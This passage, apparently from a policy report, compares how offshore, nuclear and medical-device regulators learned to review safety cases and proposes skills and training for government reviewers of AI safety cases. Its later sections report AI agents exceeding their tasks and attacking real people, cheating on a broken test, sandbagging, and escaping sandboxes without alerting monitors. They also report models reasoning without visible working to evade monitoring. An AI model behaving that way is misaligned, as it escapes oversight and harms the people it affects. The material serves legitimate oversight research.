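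Managers mostly supported the regulations but complained about bureaucracy and disagreed about how far to trust the risk figures. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other 12 mainly credited the Cullen report. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the safety cases from the effect of the Cullen inquiry, which recommended them.

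Among the workers, 72 per cent said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. But almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, so some of that confidence may have rested on a misunderstanding.

### How far to trust the 70 per cent figure

The evaluation's best-known result is that planned improvements could cut the risk of death by about 70 per cent. HSE took 13 installations whose safety cases gave risk figures for before and after the improvements. It multiplied each installation's risk per person by the number of people who worked there and added up the results. The total fell from 4 expected deaths a year to 1.19.

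Baily later described this as an estimate that average individual risk "had been reduced" by about 70 per cent through the safety case regime. This overstates the finding, because the lower figure was a prediction of the risk once companies had finished all the planned work. HSE also said that some of the reduction probably had other causes, including commercial decisions to reorganise old platforms.

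The average also depends on a few large platforms. Three old ones accounted for 82 per cent of the fall in expected deaths. Without them, HSE's published figures imply a fall of a little over half. If each installation counts equally, however many people work there, the average fall is about half. One small platform showed no improvement.

All of these numbers came from the operators and their consultants. HSE argued that many of the uncertainties would cancel out because the same calculation produced both the "before" and the "after" figures. An error that affects both figures equally, such as a leak rate set at double the true rate, does cancel out, but an error about how well a new fire wall will work affects only the "after" figure. The operators also had an interest in showing HSE that their plans would make a large difference.

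The starting figures look high as well. The 13 installations accounted for about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so at the same rate the whole industry would have expected about 50 deaths a year, equivalent to one Piper Alpha disaster every three or four years. HSE had not tested whether the sample was representative, and it may have included unusually dangerous platforms. But some operators had also deliberately erred on the side of caution, as Amoco said it did in all its risk assessments.

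The figures do at least show that companies had identified changes that, by their own estimates, would make several old platforms much safer. They don't show how much of this was due to the safety cases, let alone to HSE's reviews of them. HSE itself suggested that the knowledge that officials would examine a case might do at least as much good as the examination.

### How HSE revised the system

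From 1996, companies had to have an independent and competent person verify the equipment that safety depended on. This requirement replaced a system of certificates. HSE's assessors had already listed uncertainty about how much those certificates proved as a recurring problem in the first round of safety cases. HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* later tried to measure the effect of the change, but relied on interviews because it lacked enough data on costs and could not separate the effect of verification from other influences.

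The 2005 regulations, a larger revision, dealt with two complaints from the first round. In 1995 HSE had found that some safety cases for new designs arrived too late to influence the project, because companies could not provide much detail until the design was well advanced. The new rules replaced these cases with an earlier notification that HSE could comment on without formally accepting it. They also dropped the specific requirement for quantified risk assessment, though companies still had to assess risks suitably.

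The same revision reduced how often companies had to submit safety cases. The 1992 regulations required a revised case every three years. Under the new regulations, a single case lasted for an installation's whole life, with a thorough review every five years and a further submission before any major change. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) estimates that a typical production installation would make 6 submissions over 25 years, compared with 16 before. This allowed HSE to move staff from assessing documents to inspecting installations, which would give assessors less practice at reading safety cases but let inspectors check more often whether the cases were accurate.

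In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. The European Union responded with a directive based largely on the British system, and Britain added the directive's new requirements to its own rules in 2015. By July 2018, 320 installations had moved to the new rules. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020) reports that the people HSE consulted did not think the change had specifically increased safety protection for workers, although they saw some benefit in combining safety with environmental protection. The new rules also seem to have made safety cases longer.

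In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), Thompson and Taylor, both consultants in Aberdeen, want to keep safety cases but complain that some now exceed 800 pages, too long for most offshore workers to use. They count 41 regulations in the 2015 rules, compared with 17 in 1992, and ask whether any evidence shows that the additions reduced risk. In their view, safety cases were once a way to challenge how companies designed and ran their platforms, but have come to seem like a box-ticking exercise.

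### What shows that the reviewers learned

These revisions are good evidence that HSE learned what to ask companies for. They are weaker evidence that its assessors became better at finding flaws, which is the premise the argument for early safety cases depends on.

The paper by Brighton and colleagues is probably the best evidence that the regulator learned from the first offshore safety cases. By 1995, HSE's specialists could name common errors in explosion analysis and knew which assumptions varied from company to company. Some of that knowledge could have come only from reading many cases. But the paper doesn't show whether assessors were more likely to catch a flaw in a case in 1995 than in 1993.

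HSE also made this experience available to later assessors by publishing its assessment principles, first as a booklet and then in revised versions. The 2006 version, *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, calls them the "distilled experience" that assessors draw on. In it, HSE sets out 36 principles on matters such as how a company should look for hazards, and expects companies to explain how they have dealt with uncertainty in their risk estimates. HSE still cites the principles in its guidance on human error offshore. Written principles help an organisation keep what it has learned when staff leave, but HSE did not test whether assessors who used them did better.

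The statistics from the first round are ambiguous. The number of serious issue notes fell after May 1994, possibly because companies were writing better cases, but HSE had also changed how it used the notes. The rush of acceptances in 1995 could reflect skill or the deadline. Official notices ordering companies to make improvements rose from none in the year to March 1992 to 34 in the year to March 1995, but by then assessing safety cases had led to enforcement action against only one installation.

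Some of the assessors' skill also came from previous jobs. HSE was hiring quickly, and Baily, for example, had managed the preparation of nuclear safety cases before joining in 1992. Hiring such people would have improved the team even if nobody had learned anything from the work.

HSE could have tested its assessors with fairly little effort. In 1996 it could have given a few of the original exemplars to assessors who had not seen them, withheld the first verdicts, and checked whether the new readers found serious flaws that the first had missed. To tell whether any improvement came from experience or from hiring, it could have compared assessors who had worked through the first round with equally qualified newcomers. A regulator that requires early AI safety cases could plan such a test from the start, as long as it keeps the original submissions and a record of each reviewer's objections.

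## How reviewers gained competence in nuclear power, Australian offshore oil and infusion pumps

Britain's offshore regulator was still hiring assessors when the first safety cases arrived, but other regulators started from different positions. Britain had nuclear inspectors some years before the industry formally adopted safety cases. Australia asked for offshore safety cases before it had a regulator that could judge them well. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew infusion pumps but had little experience of safety cases when the agency asked manufacturers for them.

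### Nuclear inspectors came before the safety cases

In 1957 a reactor that made plutonium caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. Parliament responded in 1959 with an act that introduced safety licensing, according to the website History of Occupational Safety and Health, and the government set up the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. If formal safety cases date from 1965, as Feakins and colleagues say, the inspectors had about five years of experience before safety cases began. Their job was also fairly narrow at first. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* reports that they spent the 1960s mainly on the first generation of power reactors, the gas-cooled Magnox type. The act exempted Windscale. Inspectors took on fuel processing in the 1970s, the refuelling of naval submarines in 1987 and the atomic weapons plants in 1997.

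The clearest early sign of the inspectorate's competence came in the early 1970s, more than a decade after it began. One inspector was unhappy with the boiler design for a new reactor at Hartlepool, and the inspectorate stopped construction. The redesign took nearly 18 months and cost the national electricity company a great deal. To avoid facing such demands halfway through building again, the company began submitting a preliminary safety report before construction, which let inspectors object while changes were still cheap.

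The inspectorate published its first safety assessment principles, which set out what it looked for in a safety case, about two decades after it started. A plan to build an American type of reactor, cooled by pressurised water, at Sizewell had led inspectors to review whether the new type could meet British requirements, which had developed around gas-cooled reactors. The principles came out of that review. The inspectors' experience with gas-cooled reactors evidently did not equip them to judge the new type without extra work, though it may have made that work easier.

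The public inquiry into Sizewell also examined the inspectorate. Laurence Williams, chief inspector in 1999, said that having to explain what inspectors did, and why, considerably improved how they made decisions. The inspectors learned from an outsider's questions about their judgement, which ordinary reviewing might never have raised.

In 1980 it became clear that the operators of the Magnox reactors meant to run them well beyond their expected life of 20 to 25 years. The inspectorate responded with a periodic safety review of each plant, starting with Bradwell in 1987. According to Nuclear Engineering International, these reviews generally led to significant safety improvements. The reviews mainly looked for the effects of ageing, which nobody could have observed in a new plant. The magazine does not separate those effects from original mistakes, so we can't tell how many of the improvements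 corrected flaws that the first reviewers had missed.

Most of this history comes from talks that senior inspectors gave at the inspectorate's own anniversary conference, so it probably favours the successes. It also includes little about staffing. Hansard's *Nuclear Installations Inspection* records a minister telling Parliament in 1979 that every licensed site had had a designated inspector for the past three years, but having a designated inspector for each site is a low standard. In the late 2000s, despite half a century of experience, the inspectorate was short of experienced staff when companies submitted new reactor designs for assessment.

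### Australia asked for safety cases first

Australia introduced safety case legislation for offshore oil and gas in 1992, in response to the Piper Alpha disaster, and the system was fully operational from 1996. The federal government left the reviewing of safety cases to the states and the Northern Territory. It commissioned a review of the system in 1999, and in November the review's steering committee appointed two Norwegian regulators and a safety specialist from a private firm as independent experts. For their *Australian Offshore Petroleum Safety Case Review* (2000), Finnestad, Ognedal and Spence interviewed about 200 people from companies, unions and government, and audited the regulators in Western Australia, Victoria and the Northern Territory.

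They concluded that the regulators lacked skills, capacity and a consistent approach, and that nobody had clearly defined the regulators' role. For example, interviewees said that the regulators were not verifying performance standards for critical equipment and did not understand these standards well. Operators can set them to check that a safety case's assumptions about how well the equipment works remain true over the years.

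Low pay was one cause, because oil companies, consultants and regulators all competed for a small number of experts and the regulators paid significantly less than the industry. Regulators made up for the shortage by hiring consultants, sometimes even to assess safety cases. Finnestad and colleagues pointed out that the consultants then kept the experience. A regulator could therefore process safety cases for years while its own staff learned little about judging them. In such a small market, a consultant might also have worked for the company under review.

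The regulators had rejected some safety cases, partly because companies could not show that they had involved their workers, whereas Britain's offshore regulator had refused none by its 1995 deadline. But noticing that a company has not consulted its workers is much easier than finding a mistake in its risk calculations. Still, some interviewees thought the regulators were becoming more competent.

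Weak reviewers can also make safety cases worse. Wilkinson (2002), who managed the Australian government team implementing the 2000 review, argued in *Safety Cases* that operators prepare safety cases rigorously because they know a competent regulator will challenge poor work. If companies know the challenge will be feeble, they have less reason to take care, and reviewers then get poorer material to learn from.

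Finnestad and colleagues recommended a single national regulator, with 12 experts to assess safety cases and about a dozen more staff in regional offices to check compliance. The plan took almost five years to carry out, and Australia lost some of its existing expertise because of the delay. When the same three reviewers returned to check on progress, the industry association told them that staff at the old regulators felt insecure and were leaving for reasons other than low pay. Finnestad, Ognedal and Spence (2003), in *The National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority Review of Implementation Activities*, also reported concern that the project team was about to lose one of its two safety professionals.

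The National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority (NOPSA) opened on 1 January 2005. *Review of the National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority Operational Activities* (Ognedal, Griffiths and Lake, 2008) found that within three years NOPSA had written procedures for assessing safety cases, a description of the skills inspectors needed and a training programme. Almost everyone the team interviewed welcomed the change, and many praised the staff. Ognedal had helped to recommend the new body and so was not a detached judge, but the review also reported problems. The team came across many people who misunderstood the safety case system, including some inside NOPSA. The industry association complained that answering assessors' questions often meant educating the inspector. Many interviewees thought the new system would need at least five years to settle.

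A year later, another official inquiry went further. In *Offshore Petroleum Safety Regulation*, Bills and Agostini (2009) called NOPSA "seriously under-resourced". It had about 55 staff, and they estimated it needed 75, including up to 50 inspectors. This was roughly double the number of experts that the 2000 review had proposed, although the industry had grown and Bills and Agostini also wanted longer and more frequent inspections. They found that the staff had relatively little experience of drilling, marine work and offshore production. Inspectors spent 30 per cent of their time assessing safety cases, but this practice had not yet made up for the missing experience.

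Accident figures do not show whether NOPSA's reviewers had improved. Ognedal and colleagues noted that injuries had stayed level while serious incidents and gas releases had risen significantly. But activity was growing fast, and the causes of a leak may have little to do with anything an assessor could have read in a safety case.

### Pump makers and their reviewers learned together

An infusion pump delivers a drug or other fluid into a patient's body at a controlled rate. Because of persistent faults, patients had received doses that were too large, too small or late. In April 2010 the FDA published draft guidance that asked makers to include an assurance case, its term for a safety case, in the notification they file before selling a new or modified pump. The draft listed 56 potential hazards for makers to address where applicable, according to an April 2014 notice in the Federal Register,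 the US government's official journal.

Four months after the draft appeared, an FDA branch chief said that the makers' first attempts at assurance cases had not been particularly successful, according to the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). Richard Chapman, who headed the branch that reviewed the pumps, also said that preparing the cases was delaying submissions, according to the newsletter's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*.

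The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* describes the results of a pilot programme the agency ran, covering 30 notifications that makers submitted between April 2010 and August 2012. With assurance cases, makers took longer to answer the FDA's questions, but they withdrew fewer notifications and the FDA cleared more pumps for sale. The FDA's own review time did not change significantly, so the makers seem to have spent most of the extra time, which fits what Chapman had said.

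These results are encouraging but are little evidence of whether reviewers got better at finding flaws. More clearances could mean that makers explained good designs more clearly, or that reviewers found a well-organised argument persuasive. Steady review times could mean that the format saved reviewers as much time as it added, or that they did not examine the arguments very closely. The FDA was also assessing its own programme, using a small number of submissions.

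The pilot helped the FDA explain what it wanted. The final guidance, which drew on the pilot, appeared in December 2014 (Federal Register, 2014). By then, makers and reviewers had worked from a draft for more than four and a half years.

### How long it took, and what practice depended on

| Reviewers | Start | Later milestone | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear inspectorate | 1959 | First written assessment principles | About 20 |
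| Australian states and territory | 1996 | Official review finds them too weak | 4 |
| Australian national regulator | 2005 | Main procedures written, but too few staff | 3 to 4 |
| FDA pump reviewers | 2010 | Final guidance, based partly on a pilot | Almost 5 |

A new system seems to need roughly three to five years to produce workable procedures. Nobody appears to have measured how long reviewers in any of the three industries took to become able to reliably catch a serious flaw. Judging by Hartlepool and NOPSA's difficulties, that probably takes longer, unless the regulator can hire people who already know the technology.

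Pay affects whether a regulator can recruit and keep competent reviewers. People told the 2000 review in Australia that low-paid officers tended to fall back on ticking boxes, and that the better ones could earn more elsewhere. But a larger budget does not fix this quickly. NOPSA was funded by industry fees and had built up a surplus of A$5.6 million by 2008. Bills and Agostini report that a draft government review attributed the surplus partly to delays in recruitment. The industry was expanding rapidly, so companies wanted the same people.

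The number of cases matters too. Thirty notifications in 28 months is about one a month for the whole FDA, and if several reviewers shared them, each would have seen only a few a year. British offshore assessors had to assess more than 200 cases in two years. Australia had few cases, and they were divided among several governments, which is one reason Finnestad and colleagues wanted a single group to assess them all. A regulator learns little from even a large number of cases if consultants read them.

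Written guidance can pass on some of what earlier reviewers learned. NOPSA based its core procedures on those used in the British North Sea, which presumably saved years, and its advisory board checked each one for problems in Australian conditions. But assessors must still judge whether a particular argument is sound, and inexperienced assessors may cling to guidance because they don't trust their own judgement. Reviewers found Australian regulators treating guidelines as compulsory rules in 2000, and NOPSA sometimes doing the same in 2008.

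Many companies told Ognedal and colleagues that they stopped arguing and changed their safety cases to suit the assessor because this was the easiest way to get them accepted. An assessor who is wrong but never contradicted will take each change as confirmation, and more practice will only reinforce the mistake.

Reviewers can also discover their errors by visiting sites. Wilkinson had seen well-run installations submit poor safety cases, and poor installations submit cases that made them look better than they were. But NOPSA assessed new installations on paper and might not inspect one until up to a year after it began operating. Ognedal and colleagues recommended an inspection when operations began. The FDA inspected all 20 registered pump makers in a programme that began in November 2011.

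Reviewers can also check one another. HSE, which oversaw nuclear as well as offshore safety, introduced peer review of its decisions on safety cases and independent audits of how it reached them. Wilkinson says HSE's inspectors had at first pressed companies for too much detail, because they wanted enough information to judge the case and enforce it later. The resulting documents were less useful to the companies' own staff.

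Experts disagreed about how closely reviewers should work with companies while they learn. The Australian industry association wanted NOPSA's inspectors to take part in hazard studies before a company built an installation, partly so that they would understand the safety case when it arrived. NOPSA was reluctant because it feared losing its independence. Finnestad and colleagues had advised regulators to keep a little distance, particularly where their staff were too inexperienced to contest a company's assumptions. Such staff also have the most to learn from working with companies. Bills and Agostini thought NOPSA had kept too much distance, and they recommended much more contact before companies submitted their cases.

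Reviewers' own opinions are a poor guide to whether these efforts are working. In 2000, some state and territory regulators said they were satisfied with their resources, shortly before the review team found the system badly under-resourced. Nine years later, Bills and Agostini found that NOPSA thought considerably better of itself than outsiders did.

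## What a government reviewer of AI safety cases must be able to do, and how to train one

If reviewers tend to overrate themselves, as NOPSA did, a government needs to define their job so that someone else can test whether they can do it. Reviewing an AI safety case takes at least six skills, and a person can be good at one and bad at another. For example, a logician may spot a gap in an argument about hacking but be unable to run a hacking test.

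| Skill | Access needed | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the scope | The safety case and the developer's plans for the model, including use inside the company | Knowledge of who might misuse the model and what could go wrong |
| Checking that the sub-claims add up to the main claim | The safety case alone | Logic and careful reading |
| Hunting for defeaters | Raw results, incident records and the staff who produced them | Knowledge of the hazard and of how companies behave under pressure |
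| Rerunning selected tests | The model, the test tasks, computing power and a secure place to work | Machine learning and security engineering |
| Judging whether a test drew out the model's full ability | Full transcripts, versions without safeguards and ideally permission to retrain the model | Recent hands-on work with similar models |
| Stating a level of confidence | The findings from the other five | Probability, and an understanding of the decision |

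### Skills that need mostly the document

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses invented details to expand the part of the hacking template that deals with novel attacks. In its example, the developer promises to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will revise the safety case within five, and the developer will switch the model off within one day of the case failing.

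The three periods add up to seven days only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends. Barrett and colleagues state this assumption as a side-claim, so that a reviewer knows where to look for delays. A careful reader can find a mismatch in the next step. The developer argues that a new attack will do less than $1 billion of damage in seven days because no past attack did more in the seven days after its detection. But the developer's seven days include the time before detection, and the historical figure leaves out any damage done then. Barrett and colleagues don't present the fragment as a strong argument, and it makes good practice material because reviewers can find the fault without access to a model.

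The fragment also shows why reviewers need to check scope separately. As Barrett and colleagues point out, it counts only financial harm, so a reviewer could confirm every step and still learn nothing about deaths. Scope also has to include a developer's internal work, as the Hugging Face incident showed. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

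Hunting for defeaters takes the reviewer beyond the document. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. Hackers have sometimes exploited a weakness for weeks before anyone noticed, which counts directly against a promise of detection within a day.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as poor records of a shutdown drill.
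- An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that good evidence doesn't support the claim. A drill can go perfectly and executives may still hesitate to switch off a profitable model.

Reviewers rarely have time to pursue every doubt. Barrett and colleagues would start with doubts about the reasoning, then turn to those that would force the largest changes. They rank the rest by adding the probability that a doubt is justified to the confidence gained by refuting it, then dividing by the effort of investigating. In their invented example, the doubt about slow detection scores 1.38 and the one about the reluctant shutdown scores 0.85. But almost all of the first score comes from the probability (0.75) rather than the gain in confidence (0.08). A reviewer who weighted the two equally could spend weeks on likely doubts that barely affect the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing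 how much the ranking depends on the weights.

### Skills that need the model

Rerunning tests costs far more than reading about them, so a reviewer should rerun only the few whose results matter most to the conclusion. Rerunning tests can also be dangerous. AISI reported in August 2026 that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. A government that wants its own people to repeat such tests has to pay for a secure laboratory as well as staff.

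Even a result that holds up on a second run may mean little if the test was faulty. AISI once gave a model a hacking exercise that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. Someone who saw only the score would have recorded a failure and might have taken it as evidence that the model was weak at hacking. The reviewer therefore needs the transcripts and enough experience to recognise a broken test.

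A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI published an "auditing game" that tested ten methods of detecting it. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of December 2025*, further analysis found that two kinds of extra training failed to bring out the hidden abilities. One tool for examining a model's internal activity flagged suspicious features but couldn't reliably avoid false alarms. So if a developer reports that a model's score stayed low even after it was trained to try harder, the reviewer still has to ask whether that training would have worked on a model that was hiding its abilities.

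### Putting a number on confidence

The reviewer then has to tell a minister or senior official how much to trust the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of calculating this for the seven-day promise, which rests on seven judgements, each given an invented probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 0.17, if the doubts are independent. Adding up the doubts gives a minimum confidence that holds even if they are linked, but here it is zero. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every detail and report very different figures. With either method, a reviewer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each judgement to reach 95 per cent confidence in this small fragment.

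Safety specialists are wary of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. They conclude that the numbers are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than for deciding whether to trust one. They think developers and regulators can more realistically aim for a detailed shared understanding of the risks.

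They also describe a "sentencing statement", in which the evaluator gives a judgement, the reasons for it, the doubts explored and the evidence that would disprove the claim. The last item is especially useful for training because, if such evidence appears a year later, colleagues can check whether the reviewer changed the judgement.

### Five ways to train reviewers

**Written guides** are the cheapest method. Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist that covers faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, missing hazards and the biases of the people writing the case. One entry is about words that change meaning within an argument. For example, "uplift" (the extra ability a model gives an attacker) may have a stricter sense at the top of the argument than lower down. A beginner can use such a list on the first day, but it doesn't help much with deciding which of 20 faults would change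 the conclusion. Inexperienced staff can also easily turn guidance into rules, as happened at Australian regulators.

In **paired reviews**, two people read the same case separately, write down their objections and only then compare them. A newcomer can see what an experienced colleague noticed and ask why. The overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds six flaws and the other five, with three in common. The second reviewer caught half of the flaws the first found, so they probably catch about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of ten. Together they found eight, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, which is likely if the same person trained them.

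**Secondments** to developers can teach reviewers what documents can't, such as how a developer chooses its tests and what its staff leave out of the write-up. Company engineers could also spend time at the regulator. AISI's staff had some similar contact with developers through collaborations with two leading AI companies during its early research on safety case sketches. The main risk is the loss of independence that NOPSA feared. A sensible precaution would be to bar staff from reviewing a company's cases for a time after a secondment there.

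A team can also practise by writing **independent counter-cases**, arguments that the system is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution are each biased but can still produce a fair verdict by arguing against each other. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers weren't inclined to confirm that the system was safe. They suggest that the writers challenge their own case first, followed by colleagues elsewhere in the company and then outsiders. The comparison works less well if the developer has hundreds of engineers and the government has three people and no access to the model. A weak counter-case might then make the safety case look stronger than it is.

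The fifth method is practice on **cases with planted flaws**, which is the only one of the five that produces a score.

### An exercise with ten planted flaws

In an invented example, a trainer plants a flaw in ten of the 50 claims and reasoning steps in a safety case. A new reviewer finds three of the flaws and raises eight false alarms. After several rounds, each on a different case with full feedback, the reviewer finds seven and raises five false alarms.

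| Type of flaw | Planted | Found at first | Found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope too narrow | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sub-claims don't add up | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Unanswered defeater | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Test result that a rerun contradicts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test that didn't draw out full ability | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| False alarms | | 8 | 5 |

Counting false alarms prevents a reviewer from scoring well by objecting to everything. Someone who marked 35 of the 50 steps at random would also find seven flaws on average, but would raise 28 false alarms. The trained reviewer's objections are right 7 times out of 12, up from 3 out of 11. False alarms matter in real reviews because companies have to spend time answering them, and some may change a sound design to satisfy a mistaken official, as happened with safety cases in Australia. The trainer should still check each apparent false alarm carefully,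 because nobody can yet write a flawless AI safety case to use as the starting point, and some may be real faults that the trainer missed.

The total also hides a serious weakness. The reviewer still can't tell when a test has failed to draw out a model's ability, and an inability argument depends most on that judgment. A manager who saw only "seven out of ten" might assign this person a case that rests on an inability argument.

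Luck could explain some of the improvement. A reviewer with an even chance of catching each flaw in both rounds would catch at least four more flaws in the second round than in the first about 6 per cent of the time. The trainer should therefore look at the average improvement across a group. Half the group should review case A first and the other half case B, because one may be easier.

Exercises may teach faster than real reviews because the trainer can reveal the answers the same afternoon. At the learning rate in the earlier invented model (k = 0.1), a reviewer would need about ten real reviews to raise their chance of catching a flaw from 0.3 to 0.7.

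Someone who finds seven-tenths of the planted flaws won't necessarily find seven-tenths of the flaws in a real case. People search harder when they know there is something to find. They may also learn what kinds of flaw their trainer likes to plant, and a real case can contain a kind the trainer didn't imagine. AISI's auditing game had a similar limitation, because its models had been set up to hide abilities until someone supplied a password. According to the LessWrong summary, models that learn to underperform on their own may be harder to catch, while models that reason openly about their strategy may be easier.

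Trainers can reduce some of these problems by including cases with no planted flaws, imposing realistic deadlines and having someone play a developer who disputes every objection. They can also use old cases in which a flaw was discovered only after the decision.

### Who could review safety cases today

Britain's AISI probably has the most relevant experience. It began in 2023 and had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems by December 2025. That work is useful practice for rerunning tests and judging whether they drew out a model's ability, but less useful for deciding whether a company's whole argument holds when a release depends on the decision. AISI isn't responsible for such decisions, and in October 2026 it said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

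Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is about an eighth of AISI's budget, which would make AISI's roughly $80 million. Britain was spending £13 million a year on offshore safety in the early 1990s, before it expanded the work to handle safety cases.

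CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. Some critics fear the move will politicise the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring more attention and money.

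CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders have one fewer way to correct its mistakes. Britain's nuclear inspectors improved when a public inquiry made them explain their decisions. A more secure legal basis might help CAISSI retain what its staff learn. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a congressional committee had approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it.

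The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, so it has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. It could use them to obtain the documents and model access that several of the six skills require, but it would still need people who know what to ask for.

Governments struggle to recruit these people. Barrett and colleagues cite a workshop at which British regulators said they had too few technical experts and found it hard to hire people with AI backgrounds. They also cite a figure that fewer than 1 per cent of new American AI PhDs go into government, while private careers pay far more. If each body published how many people it had trained in each of the six skills and how they scored, we would know more about how many of its staff can do each part of the job than we can learn from its budget or headcount.

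### Which skills will last

Reviewers who start on inability arguments will later have to judge control arguments, which depend on safeguards. One common safeguard is a monitor, often another AI model, that checks a model's actions and sometimes reads its written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May and drawing on 25 expert interviews, had predicted a decline. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

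The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. It also reports that in the weakest simulated sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain the model), 45 per cent of the escape attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with below 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude with its safeguards switched off. In a separate pre-release test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide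 or takes long reasoning.

These results mean that some of a reviewer's knowledge goes out of date quickly. Someone who learned to look for warning signs in a model's written reasoning will find fewer if the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model detects signs that it is being tested. Knowledge of particular hacking exercises, or of the best prompts for drawing out a model's abilities, may stay useful for only a model generation or two.

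Assumptions about what models are likely to do can become outdated just as easily. Barrett and colleagues asked a panel of 50 experts, simulated by a small OpenAI model whose knowledge ended in October 2023, how likely each of eight defeaters was to be justified. The panel's estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent for seven of them, but only 19 per cent for the possibility that a model would scheme and get round the testers' retraining. The answers varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise, but answers can be consistent and still out of date, as could those of a human reviewer who stopped following the research in 2023.

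Skill in checking an argument's logic stays useful for much longer. For example, a safety case could report the same Claude result in two ways. The model refused to try to escape in 64 per cent of its runs, and AISI left those runs out of its calculation. If the refusal rate was the same in the weakest sandbox, the model tried to escape in 36 of every 100 runs there and escaped undetected in about 16. By counting the refusals, a developer could truthfully report an escape rate of 16 per cent, but this would be a misleading measure of the monitor because much of the apparent safety came from the model's refusals. A reviewer who had learned to check denominators by working on inability cases could catch this without knowing how the monitor worked.

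Scepticism about searches that find nothing also carries over, as do procedures such as recording objections before discussing them and keeping consultants away from their own clients' cases. Knowledge of elicitation partly carries over. Reviewers will still need to ask whether testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's capabilities, but they will have to keep relearning how much effort is enough.

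A government could measure how much reviewing skill carries over from inability cases to control cases by giving control cases with planted flaws to reviewers trained only on inability cases and to equally qualified newcomers. Suppose training had raised the first group's score on inability cases from three flaws out of ten to seven. If they then found five in the control cases and the newcomers found three, half of the four-flaw gain would have carried over, which corresponds to t = 0.5 in the earlier model. If they found no more than the newcomers, t would be zero. Practice on inability cases would then be poor preparation for the more dangerous models, and the government would do better to start training reviewers on draft control cases immediately.

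## Safety case teams inside AI companies

A government reviewer can only work with what the developer sends, so if nobody inside the company has first looked for flaws in the safety case, the reviewer spends time on elementary faults. Britain's offshore assessors did this when safety cases arrived with whole sections missing. One premise of the argument for requiring safety cases early is that a legal duty would make developers build and keep teams that do this work.

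Internal assurance capacity is a company's ability to produce and check grounds for confidence in its own systems. It consists of people who write the safety case, other people who look for flaws in it, someone with the power to stop the project, and records that remain usable after the staff who made them have left. Some of these are of little use without the others. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives to warn them about poor security months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked other organisations. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees saw the problem but had no power to stop the tests. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues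 people report.

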